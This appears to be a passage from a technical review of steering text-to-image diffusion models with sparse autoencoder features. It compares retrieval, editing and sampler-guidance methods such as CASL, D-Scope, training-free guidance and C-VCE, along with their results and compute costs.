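For smiling, the map is trained to make the change from the original image to the generated, edited one point in the same direction in CLIP's space as the change from "face" to "smiling face". A second loss term penalizes differences between the two images. Training uses 1,000 real images per concept.

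Each column of $W_\Delta$ belongs to one feature, and CASL matches the concept to the feature with the largest column. To steer, CASL adds that column, multiplied by the feature's current value and a chosen strength. The edit therefore uses a newly learned direction rather than the feature's decoder direction, so a successful edit does not show that the decoder direction represents the concept.

*CASL* tests the method on small generators of faces, churches and dogs. Baker incorrectly states that the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5. On faces, the paper compares CASL with five editing methods across five attributes, with 32 images each. CASL had the highest EPR for every attribute. For smiling, it scored 4.47, while the next best method, SwiftEdit, scored 3.36. CASL also preserved the person's identity better than SwiftEdit for all five attributes.

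These EPR results depend on which classifier scores the faces. CASL led on all five attributes with the original classifier, ResNet18, but on only one when a vision transformer scored the same images. Its lead on smiling disappeared with each of the three other classifiers tested. Results also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 2.3 for smiling.

In *CASL*, a simple classifier that used only the best-matched feature identified the five attributes with 66 to 76 percent accuracy, compared with 82 to 99 percent when it used the best 16. But editing precision fell as more features were added, so CASL edits with only one. By contrast, ESSI may have failed with people because it used too few features. No fixed number of features is likely to suit every concept.

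On SDXL Turbo, CASL's removal scores stayed near 50, and the method disturbed the other objects nearly as often as it removed the target. Baker tried 34 training settings and tested CASL at the bottleneck, the block that the *CASL* paper uses, with similar results.

The editing rule probably explains much of the failure at insertion. CASL multiplies its direction by the feature's current value, so the edit does nothing where the feature is inactive. The insertion ratio was exactly 0 for 13 of the 20 objects, which suggests that the chosen feature was never active in the pictures being edited. A feature related to smiling may be slightly active on most faces, but a sandwich feature is unlikely to be active in a picture of a bear. The test is therefore better evidence about using CASL to insert new objects than about the facial edits it was designed for.

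The amount of compute CASL needs is also uncertain. *CASL* reports about six hours on one GPU to train the SAE, then a few minutes for the map. Baker's figure of 56.3 quadrillion operations assumes 5,000 training steps, each with a pass through the generator and CLIP. Baker had to choose the number of steps because *CASL* doesn't give it, and the total number of operations is proportional to it.

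### Searching a dictionary by text

ESSI and CASL both need images for every new concept. D-Scope, by Xu and colleagues, instead prepares a visual index of the dictionary once. A user can then search the index with any phrase, and no model has to caption the features.

To build the index, they generate 10,000 images. For each feature, they find the position in every image where it is most active and keep the 64 images with the highest values. They crop a small patch around each of those positions. In SANA-Sprint, a patch is an eighth of the image's width. SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, turns each patch into a vector $e_{ij}$. The feature's entry in the index is an average of these vectors, weighted by the activation values $a_{ij}$ and rescaled to length 1:

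$$v_i = \text{normalize}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\, e_{ij}\right).$$

Direct retrieval encodes a phrase such as "red dress" as a vector and selects the feature whose entry has the highest cosine similarity to that vector. This can return a feature for dresses in general, because the phrase describes both an object and a color. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the vector for a reference phrase, such as "dress", from the original vector before searching.

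For example, let "dress" be (1, 0) and "red dress" be (0.8, 0.6). In direct retrieval for "red dress", a dress feature at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a feature for red things at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the dress feature ranks first. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" leaves (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) after rescaling. The dress feature then scores −0.32 and the red feature 0.95.

D-Scope then adds the selected feature's decoder direction at every denoising step, inside a mask that SAM 3 draws around the object. The strength $\rho$ sets the length of the added vector as a fraction, such as 0.15, of the typical activation length at that step.

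The patches also let users check a selected feature before they edit anything. Without this check, a search can mislead them because it always returns the closest feature, even if the dictionary contains nothing suitable. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that SAEs often lack the concepts users want. Its method removes the least useful features and adds a small set tied to concepts the user specifies. This improved interpretability by 32.1 percent and steerability by 14.5 percent across vision-language models and image generation. As with SAEmnesia, someone has to choose the concepts in advance.

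### A thousand single-feature edits

Xu and colleagues tested D-Scope on 100 target concepts, with ten prompts for each. The concepts are divided equally among five categories: color, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair), and state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). Half of the prompts don't specify the attribute, and the other half specify a conflicting one, such as a closed rosebud when the target is "rose in full bloom".

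The benchmark uses SigLIP 2 to measure how much closer the edited region comes to the target phrase, and it also measures how much the rest of the picture changes. The main reference is an oracle that, unlike D-Scope, has access to a second run generated from a prompt that already includes the requested change. The oracle takes the difference between the two runs' average activations inside the region and adds it within the same mask.

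The table gives the gain in similarity, multiplied by 1,000:

| Generator | Direct retrieval, average of 15 dictionaries | Contrastive retrieval, average | Contrastive retrieval, best dictionary | Oracle | Best dictionary as share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 29.0 | 78% |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 86% |

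Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval for every dictionary in all three generators. The average dictionary reached 79, 69 and 82 percent of the oracle's gain in the three generators, respectively. Color and texture were easier to change than state and geometry, perhaps partly because a small patch may not show, for example, whether an umbrella is open.

To get these gains, Xu and colleagues generated images for each edit at ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5, and kept the one with the largest gain. A user who runs a single strength should expect less. SigLIP 2 also selects the feature, chooses the strength and scores the result, so an edit could look successful because of a weakness in the encoder. The oracle's strength is chosen the same way, which makes the percentages more reliable than the absolute gains. But the oracle's direction doesn't depend on SigLIP 2, so the comparison may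 still favor D-Scope. Adding a randomly chosen feature to the benchmark would show how much of the gain comes from trying ten strengths.

A larger gain in the region also doesn't mean the rest of the picture is better preserved. In SANA, contrastive retrieval changed the area outside the region more than direct retrieval did for all 15 dictionaries. Doubling the strength of one of the features for a red dress from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

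### Features that a search cannot reach

D-Scope indexes a feature only if it was active in at least 64 of the 10,000 images. Across the 30 dictionaries that Xu and colleagues used for steering, 41.3 percent of the features met this requirement. The number that met it ranged from 373 to 18,298 of the 18,432 features in each dictionary. The requirement seriously limits searches for rare content, because a feature that responds to one image in 1,000 would be active in about ten of the images, and no phrase could retrieve it.

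A small index can be enough for editing common attributes. The best dictionary for Nitro-1-PixArt had 1,567 searchable features and reached a gain of 22.6, while one with 18,189 reached 18.5. The dictionaries were also trained differently, so this doesn't show that a smaller index is better in itself.

To suppress artistic styles, Xu and colleagues selected features using labeled images instead of the text index. They generated images of ten styles and chose one feature per style with a version of SAeUron's score. Suppressing a style's selected feature hid the style in 53.8 percent of images in SANA-Sprint and 44 percent in Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 percent when they suppressed another style's feature. SAeUron removed styles in more than 95 percent of images, but it used a different generator and a dictionary trained specifically on styles.

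Human annotations also helped them select a single SANA-Sprint feature that detects nudity well. On 118 new images, the feature had a higher activation for a randomly chosen image with nudity than for one without it 98 percent of the time.

### How the costs grow

D-Scope's compute depends mainly on the number of features, while that of ESSI, CASL and SAeUron depends mainly on the number of concepts. D-Scope's largest index needs vectors for up to about 1.2 million patches (18,298 × 64). SigLIP 2's image encoder has about 400 million parameters and divides each patch into 576 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, building the index takes roughly 540 quadrillion operations, excluding image generation.

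| Method | Cost paid once (trillions of operations) | Cost of each new concept (trillions) | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning every feature | one model call per feature | a text search | one more call per feature |
| SAeUron | – | 250,000 | small |
| CASL | – | 78,600 with strength search | larger map to train |
| ESSI with probe | – | 27.9 | small |
| ESSI with image search | – | 30,600 | small |
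| D-Scope | about 540,000 | less than 1 | up to 64 more patches per feature |

Building the D-Scope index takes about as much computation as searching for two concepts with SAeUron, 18 concepts with ESSI and an image search, or 19,000 concepts with ESSI's probes alone. A team that wants to remove 20 known objects therefore has little reason to build an index just to save computation. An index makes more sense for an editing tool where users type arbitrary phrases, because each search takes only one or two text encodings and one comparison per feature. The user still has to find a suitable strength, and each trial requires generating an image.

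The methods also suit different concepts. ESSI needs a concept that a segmentation model can outline, which rules out most styles and moods. D-Scope can search for an adjective, but its benchmark tests changes to an existing object, not the removal of an object from every picture. Baker used different generators and measures from Xu and colleagues, so comparing their scores doesn't show which method finds better features.

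For a long list of objects, reducing the image search would save the most computation. Finding features and probe-set strengths for 1,000 objects with ESSI would take 27.9 quadrillion operations, less than the image search for a single object. The probe version could therefore cover the whole list first, and checking a few edited images would show which objects need an image search. That search could probably be smaller too. Only 49 of the 980 images at each strength show the target object, and the rest are used to check for damage to the other 19 objects. Trying the seven strengths on 100 images each would take about 3 quadrillion operations, roughly 80 times fewer than SAeUron's full search, but the chosen strengths would be less certain.

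## Guiding the sampler with a predictor of the feature

Guidance changes the noisy image, whereas ESSI and D-Scope both end by editing the denoiser's activations. At each denoising step, a predictor scores how well the emerging picture meets a goal, and the sampler shifts the noisy image to raise the score. The predictor can be a classifier trained for one concept, an existing vision network or, in principle, the SAE itself.

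### Classifier guidance from Bayes' rule

Suppose a user wants pictures with a property $y$, such as containing a horse. Bayes' rule relates the noisy images that lead to such pictures to noisy images in general:

$$p(x_t\mid y) = \frac{p(y\mid x_t)\,p(x_t)}{p(y)} .$$

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x_t$ removes $p(y)$, which doesn't depend on the image:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t) .$$

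The denoiser already supplies the first term on the right, because its predicted noise approximates $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$. Multiplying the equation by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives classifier guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t) .$$

The last gradient gives the direction in which to change each number in the noisy image to make a horse more likely. The sampler removes the predicted noise, so subtracting the gradient from the prediction moves the image toward a horse. Classifier-free guidance gets a similar gradient from the difference between two noise predictions.

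The formula uses the probability of a horse given the noisy image. A classifier trained on photographs estimates the probability given a clean image, and its output for an image that is almost all noise means very little. Bansal, Chu and colleagues note in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) that an off-the-shelf classifier fails for this reason when used directly. Dhariwal and Nichol, who introduced classifier guidance in 2021, trained their classifier on images at different noise levels. A later team retrained CLIP from scratch on noisy images before using it for guidance.

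Ye, Lin and colleagues, in *TFG*, write the target of such training as

$$f(x_t,t) = \mathbb E\big[f(x_0)\mid x_t\big] ,$$

the average score of all the clean pictures that the noisy image could still become. If half of them contain a horse, the right answer is 0.5.

Training on noise also makes the gradient more useful. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that averaging a loss over random noise limits how steep the loss can be. For a loss that never exceeds 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, or about 8 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.8 for $\sigma = 1$. Without such a limit, a change too small to see can drastically alter the classifier's output.

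### One predictor for every feature

The most direct way to apply this to a dictionary would be to train one noise-aware classifier per feature, or 5,120 for a single block of SDXL Turbo. Each classifier needs labeled images. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (2023) shows that one target can need only about three minutes of labeling, but at that rate 5,120 features would take 256 hours.

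Adapters have the same problem. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what the generator produces. Concept Sliders, a method by Gandikota and colleagues, trains one for each concept. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, give the guidance behind it as

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_-) ,$$

where the prompt $c$ contains the concept and $c_-$ leaves it out, as in "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". Once the adapter has learned to reproduce this difference, generation needs no gradient. But in this form somebody has to describe the concept in words, and most of the SDXL Turbo features have no caption.

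*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that postpones training until a user makes a request. Starting from one example image, the method moves toward more probable images at several noise levels and combines the results into a simple distribution. The noise prediction for that distribution replaces the prompted pass in classifier-free guidance, so no trained predictor is needed. An optional adapter, trained for that one query, improved the results on two small benchmarks of colored digits and faces. Because each query needs its own adapter, the computation for this optional step still grows with the number of queries.

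Training a separate classifier for each feature is wasteful. One network with 5,120 outputs could share nearly all its computation across features, and an SAE could label the training images automatically. The SAE encoder is already such a predictor. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a linear detector for one feature, and a single matrix multiplication computes all 5,120 scores. We still need a way to turn a score into guidance without training anything else.

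### Guidance with any differentiable score

General guidance, which most papers call training-free guidance, applies the score to the clean-image estimate instead of the noisy image. In the version by Bansal and colleagues, each step runs as follows:

1. The denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampler computes the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$. In a latent diffusion model, the image decoder turns this estimate into pixels.
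2. A scoring network $f$ processes the estimate, and a loss $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the goal $y$.
3. Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on every number in $x_t$. It runs backward through the scoring network, the image decoder and the denoiser.
4. The sampler corrects the predicted noise and takes an ordinary denoising step:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(\hat x_0),y\big) .$$

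The function $s(t)$ sets the guidance strength. The scoring network can be any differentiable model, such as an object detector, a face recognizer or CLIP with a text description, and users can add several losses together.

When this correction is too weak, a second one changes the clean estimate directly. A few steps of gradient descent find a change $\Delta$ that lowers the loss of $\hat x_0 + \Delta$, and the sampler then uses the noise prediction that would have produced the changed estimate:

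$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\Delta .$$

If one number in the grid has $x_t = 1$, predicted noise 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, its clean estimate is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.875. To raise the estimate by 0.1, the formula lowers the predicted noise by (0.8/0.6) × 0.1 = 0.133, to 0.367, which gives (1 − 0.6 × 0.367)/0.8 = 0.975. Bansal and colleagues call this method backward guidance. Its gradient steps take less computation because they don't require backpropagation through the denoiser.

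The last ingredient is recurrence. After a denoising step, the program adds fresh noise to return the image to the previous noise level,

$$x_t' = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon' ,$$

and repeats the step. This gives the denoiser another chance to repair unnatural changes while keeping some of the progress toward the goal.

Ye and colleagues combined these ingredients with one more, adding noise to the clean estimate before scoring it, which smooths the score. Their framework, TFG, contains five earlier methods as special cases:

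| Method | Gradient through the denoiser | Gradient on the clean estimate only | Smoothed score | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | yes | – | – | – |
| LGD | yes | – | yes | – |
| FreeDoM | yes | – | – | yes |
| MPGD | – | yes | – | – |
| Universal guidance | yes | yes | – | yes |
| TFG | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These methods all rely on an approximation. The exact formula uses the predictor's average score over the possible pictures, while general guidance uses its score for the average picture. Suppose a noisy image could become a red car or a blue car with equal probability. The exact probability of "red" is 0.5, but the clean estimate averages the two cars into a purple blur, and a color classifier may give that blur a "red" score close to 0. The approximation improves as the noise falls and fewer pictures remain possible.

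### Results on labels, birds and text

Bansal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion with CLIP, a segmentation network, a face recognizer, an object detector and a style image. Their only evidence is example pictures, which mostly match the goal and look realistic. Each kind of guidance needed its own settings. The strength ranged from 6 for style to 20,000 for faces, and the number of passes per step ranged from 2 to 10. These strengths are then multiplied by a common factor that depends on the noise level.

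Papers differ on whether backward guidance is needed. Bansal and colleagues needed it to get the right objects in the right places with a generator trained on ImageNet, but the first correction alone was enough for Stable Diffusion. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) treats it as necessary. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, dropped it because it often corrupted their images.

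Ye and colleagues provide the broadest measurements, with 16 tasks and more than 2,000 GPU-hours of experiments. In one task, a generator of tiny images (CIFAR10) had to produce a given class out of ten, and a separate classifier judged the results. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 85 percent. TFG got closer to this with more passes per step:

| Task | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
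| CIFAR10, 10 classes | 52.0% | 66.8% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 classes | 40.9% | 52.3% | 59.8% |
| Bird species | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Four passes take about four times as long as one. Image quality on CIFAR10 also improved with more passes, but got worse again at around ten. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) improved image quality without adding time by using a calibrated off-the-shelf classifier.

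The bird task shows how much guidance depends on what the generator would draw without it. The ImageNet generator was not conditioned to draw a bird, so only the classifier's gradient steered it toward one. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used classifier-free guidance to select one of 30 kinds of bird and the classifier's gradient to select one of 143 species within them. Accuracy rose to between 26 and 30 percent. But a generator that always drew the right kind of bird and a random species of it would be right 21 percent of the time, so most of that accuracy may come from the class label.

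Guidance can also produce combinations that are rare in the training data. With two scores, one for gender and one for hair color, Ye and colleagues got a blond man in 46.7 percent of attempts, although only 1 percent of the training images show one.

### When the score rises but the picture doesn't follow

General guidance has to start early, because the early steps determine the layout, but that is when the clean estimate is worst. Lee and Lee analyze this for generators that predict different things. Let $t$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. If a network's prediction has an error of size $\delta$, the error in the clean estimate is

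$$\frac{1-t}{t}\,\delta \;\text{ for noise},\qquad (1-t)\,\delta \;\text{ for velocity},\qquad \delta \;\text{ for the clean image itself.}$$

At $t = 0.05$, the factors are 19, 0.95 and 1. These factors alone don't determine how accurate the estimates are, because noise is easy to predict when the input is almost all noise, which makes $\delta$ smaller. With perfect networks, all three estimates would be identical.

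Lee and Lee trained small networks that differed only in what they predicted, using data that lay on two crossed lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3 percent of the samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, compared with 21.5 percent when it predicted velocity and 0.5 percent when it predicted noise. Their comparison of large image generators is consistent with this result, but it is weaker evidence because those models also differ in architecture. These results suggest that guidance will work poorly on the generators used in most SAE research, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL and DiT-XL/2 all predict noise.

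A second problem is the adversarial gradient, which raises the score through patterns that mean nothing to a person. Shen and colleagues demonstrated this without a diffusion model by starting from random backgrounds and taking 1,000 gradient steps toward "rooster" or "goldfinch". The result resembled the bird when they used a classifier trained on noisy images, but was unrecognizable when they used an ordinary classifier, ResNet-50. When they guided a real generator toward "indigo bird", the loss sometimes fell low even though the picture showed no such bird.

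Their remedy averages the gradient over ten randomly shifted, resized, recolored or partly masked copies of the clean estimate, since a meaningless pattern rarely survives all of these changes. They also adapt the step size to the gradient. On text prompts, the two changes together raised the CLIP score from 25.9 for the best earlier method to 27.7. They used one CLIP model for guidance and a larger one to score the results, so that an adversarial pattern is less likely to count as a success. They acknowledge that only training can remove the problem completely.

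The usual accuracy measure misses such failures because it counts any image that the classifier accepts. Lee and Lee found that 15 of 17 recent papers used evaluations that would miss them. They added a second measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the guided images and real photographs of the same species, which is lower when the two sets look more alike. Under strong guidance, DiT-XL/2 had higher accuracy than JiT-H, a model that predicts the clean image (29.6 percent compared with 26.0 percent). But DiT-XL/2 had a worse FID (36.7 compared with 30.6), and its birds repeated a few poses against dark backgrounds.

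### A feature's activation as the score

An SAE feature's value is differentiable, so it can serve as the score in general guidance. No published work seems to have tested this. The derivation below uses the formulas above and what is known about the dictionaries.

The first decision is which value to use. After TopK, the gradient of an inactive feature is zero and gives the sampler no direction. The score should therefore be the value before TopK and ReLU:

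$$u_i(h) = w_i\cdot(h-b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i .$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is its entry in $b_{\text{act}}$. In the toy dictionary, feature 6 had a value of 1 before TopK and 0 afterward. The gradient of $u_6$ is the feature's encoder direction, (½, ½, −½, −½). Moving the activation more than 2 units in that direction would raise feature 6 above 3 and into the top two. Candlelight would then drop out of the top two, so raising one feature can switch off another.

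**A dictionary on an external image encoder.** The program computes the clean estimate, passes the picture to an encoder $E$ such as CLIP or DINOv2, and reads the feature there:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,u_i\big(E(\hat x_0)\big) .$$

The minus sign appears because the goal is to raise a score rather than lower a loss. If the encoder produces one vector per image patch, the program can average $u_i$ over the patches inside a mask, which lets the user choose where the feature should appear. One dictionary could guide any generator that outputs pixels.

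The program must preprocess activations exactly as they were during the SAE's training. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, subtracts the mean activation and rescales each vector to length 1. This rescaling prevents guidance from raising the score just by making the activation vector longer. Guiding the sampler this way still has all the weaknesses of general guidance, including poor estimates early in sampling, adversarial gradients and the need to backpropagate through several networks.

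**A dictionary on the denoiser itself.** Here the program reads the feature from the activation $h(x_t,t)$ that the denoiser computes anyway:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,u_i\big(h(x_t,t)\big) .$$

This is closer to classifier guidance than to general guidance. The denoiser was built for noisy images, so it serves as the noise-aware network, and the SAE adds only a linear layer. This approach requires no estimate of the clean image, and backpropagation covers only the layers before the chosen block. The dictionary has to work at every step. Cywiński and Deja's dictionaries do, because they were trained on data from the whole denoising run.

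The value $u_i$ is not a log-probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't fix the strength. A small calibration could change that. For each step, a researcher could fit two numbers, $a_t$ and $b_t$, so that

$$p(y\mid x_t) \approx \sigma\big(a_t\,u_i + b_t\big)$$

matches how often the finished picture contains the concept. The gradient of the logarithm is then $a_t\,(1-p)\,\nabla u_i$, which weakens as the concept becomes certain. For 50 steps, this takes 100 numbers per feature instead of a whole classifier, and automatic segmentation could supply the labels. Cywiński and Deja's classifier, which named objects from about two features each at most denoising steps, suggests that the features carry enough information for this.

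At the first steps, the calibrated gradient would probably be weak, because early features only roughly predict where things will end up. The gradients could also be adversarial. The denoiser was trained on noisy images, but not on images altered to raise one feature, so a feature could become active without the later layers drawing anything. Both versions are a poor fit for one-step generators, which have no later step to repair an unnatural change.

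One could avoid gradients altogether by generating several candidates and continuing with those in which the feature is most active. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) develops breadth-first and depth-first searches of this kind with a general scoring function. An SAE feature's activation could serve as the score, and TopK would no longer be a problem, but every extra candidate requires another run.

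### Pictures of what an encoder represents

In the closest published work, Shirahama and colleagues guided a generator toward a complete activation vector instead of one dictionary entry. They took the vector that an image encoder produces for a photograph and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate a new picture with nearly the same vector, using the squared distance between the two vectors as the loss. They call the vector a feature, in a different sense from an SAE feature. Comparing the new picture with the photograph shows what the vector encodes and what it leaves out.

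The numerical match was very close. For CLIP's image encoder and 100 photographs from the MS-COCO collection, the average squared distance in a repeat run was 0.06, compared with 1.30 for the nearest other photograph in the collection. Three students rated the pictures from 1 (unrecognizable) to 4 (acceptably similar). The average rating was only about 2.5, although the main objects were recognizable in roughly nine out of ten ratings.

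One picture had a vector very close to that of a grey fox, but none of the three raters could recognize a fox in it. Another showed a wolf with scrambled anatomy. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that such cases may reflect flaws in CLIP. Adversarial gradients would also produce such pictures, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In a test with captions, the team guided the generator toward each caption's vector. The generated pictures had an average CLIP cosine similarity of 0.60 to their captions, compared with 0.25 for the real photographs the captions describe, yet they looked nothing like those photographs. A high score from the network that supplied the gradient is therefore no evidence that the concept is visible in the picture.

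The same procedure could show what an SAE feature represents, even if no image in a sample activates it, but it takes a lot of compute. To get such close matches, the team ran 1,000 denoising steps, with 1,000 passes at each of the first five steps and 8 at each of the others, for a total of 12,960 passes. One picture took 8,830 seconds and 15.1 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Generating one picture for each of 5,120 features would take 523 days on that card.

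### Building the concepts into the generator

C-VCE, Oueslati and colleagues' method that puts a layer of named concepts inside the U-Net, avoids most of this by training the predictor and the generator together. The loss has one term for predicting the noise and one for predicting the concepts. To make a face smile, the program sets the smile concept to 1, then uses classifier-free guidance to amplify the difference between this pass and one that uses the model's own predicted concepts.

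C-VCE is meant to explain a classifier's decision by finding a small, realistic change that reverses it. The program therefore confines the edit to a mask and restores the original photograph outside it.

The program still computes the classifier's gradient from the clean estimate at every step to decide where the mask goes. The gradient determines where the edit happens but not what it contains, so an adversarial gradient can do less harm.

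Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE on photographs of faces with L-DVCE, which edits images by classifier guidance:

| Measure | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that change the classifier's decision | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average pixel change | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Person still recognized | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Images in which a face detector fails | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Classifier accepts a beard added to a woman | 1.3% | 74.8% |

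C-VCE changes the photographs less than L-DVCE does and ruins fewer of them, but it succeeds slightly less often. As the strength increased, L-DVCE produced glowing white teeth, while C-VCE's smiles stayed natural.

In the last row, C-VCE leaves the face almost unchanged when asked for a woman with a beard. Such images are rare in the training data, and the concept layer applies the correlations it has learned between attributes to its edits. Oueslati and colleagues count this as an advantage, since L-DVCE adds an unconvincing beard. But the nearly unchanged face doesn't show whether a beard would change the classifier's decision.

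### When a trained predictor pays for itself

A per-feature predictor costs more to prepare but less to use. Let $T$ be the time to train one, $p$ the extra time it adds to each image and $g$ the extra time for general guidance. For $m$ images of the same feature, the totals are $T + mp$ and $mg$, so the two methods break even at

$$m^* = \frac{T}{g-p} .$$

The published work gives no training time per predictor, so the following values are assumptions. Training takes one GPU-hour, and the trained adapter adds no time per image. An unguided image takes 3 seconds, close to what Kim and Ghadiyaram measured for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Decoding and scoring the clean estimate together take as long as one forward pass through the denoiser, and each backward pass takes twice as long as its forward pass. General guidance therefore takes six times as long as plain generation (1 + 1 for the forward passes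 and 2 + 2 for the backward ones). Guidance with a feature read halfway through the denoiser takes twice as long as plain generation, because the backward pass covers only half of the network. Only the 8,830 seconds in the last row were measured, and nearly all of that time is in addition to plain generation.

| Guidance | Extra time per image | Break-even for one feature | Break-even for 5,120 features |
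|---|---|---|---|
| Feature read inside the denoiser | 3 s | 1,200 images | 6.1 million images |
| Clean estimate, one pass per step | 15 s | 240 images | 1.2 million images |
| Clean estimate, four passes per step | 69 s | 52 images | 270,000 images |
| Shirahama and colleagues | 8,830 s | 1 image | 2,100 images |

The column for one feature matters most, because people only need to train predictors for the features they use. Training predictors for all 5,120 features in advance would occupy one GPU for 213 days. A company that wants the same style in thousands of pictures should train an adapter. A researcher who wants ten pictures for each of several hundred features should use general guidance. The break-even points are proportional to the training time, so if a predictor took ten minutes to train, they would all fall to a sixth of their current values.

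The calculation treats all results as equally good, but they aren't. At the CIFAR10 success rates, a successful image takes on average about 35 seconds with one pass per step (18/0.52), 94 seconds with four (72/0.77) and 3.5 seconds with a trained predictor (3/0.85). If a reliable check can reject the failures, repeating a short run is faster than doing one long run, although the pictures from four passes also looked more natural.

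### Guidance compared with a decoder direction

Adding a decoder direction needs no gradient, so the program doesn't have to store the denoiser's intermediate results for backpropagation. It adds one vector at each chosen position, which takes almost no time. By the break-even calculation, training a predictor would never save compute compared with this edit. Guidance is worth considering only where the direct edit gives poor results.

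A direct edit uses the feature's decoder direction, while guidance uses the encoder row, which detects the feature, and relies on the denoiser to produce an image that activates it. Cassano and colleagues concluded that features detect concepts better than they control them, so guidance might work for some features whose decoder directions fail.

Guidance is most promising for removing a concept. The large negative multipliers in SAeUron push activations far past zero and outside their normal range. Guidance could instead lower the feature's value after TopK and ReLU. The gradient becomes zero as soon as the feature is inactive, which hinders insertion but here stops the push. The concept could still survive in other features.

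A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same features of the same generator, at strengths that change the picture equally. A vision model whose gradients were not used for guidance would judge whether the concept is visible. The comparison would also need a randomly chosen feature as a control, because guidance with enough passes might raise almost any score.
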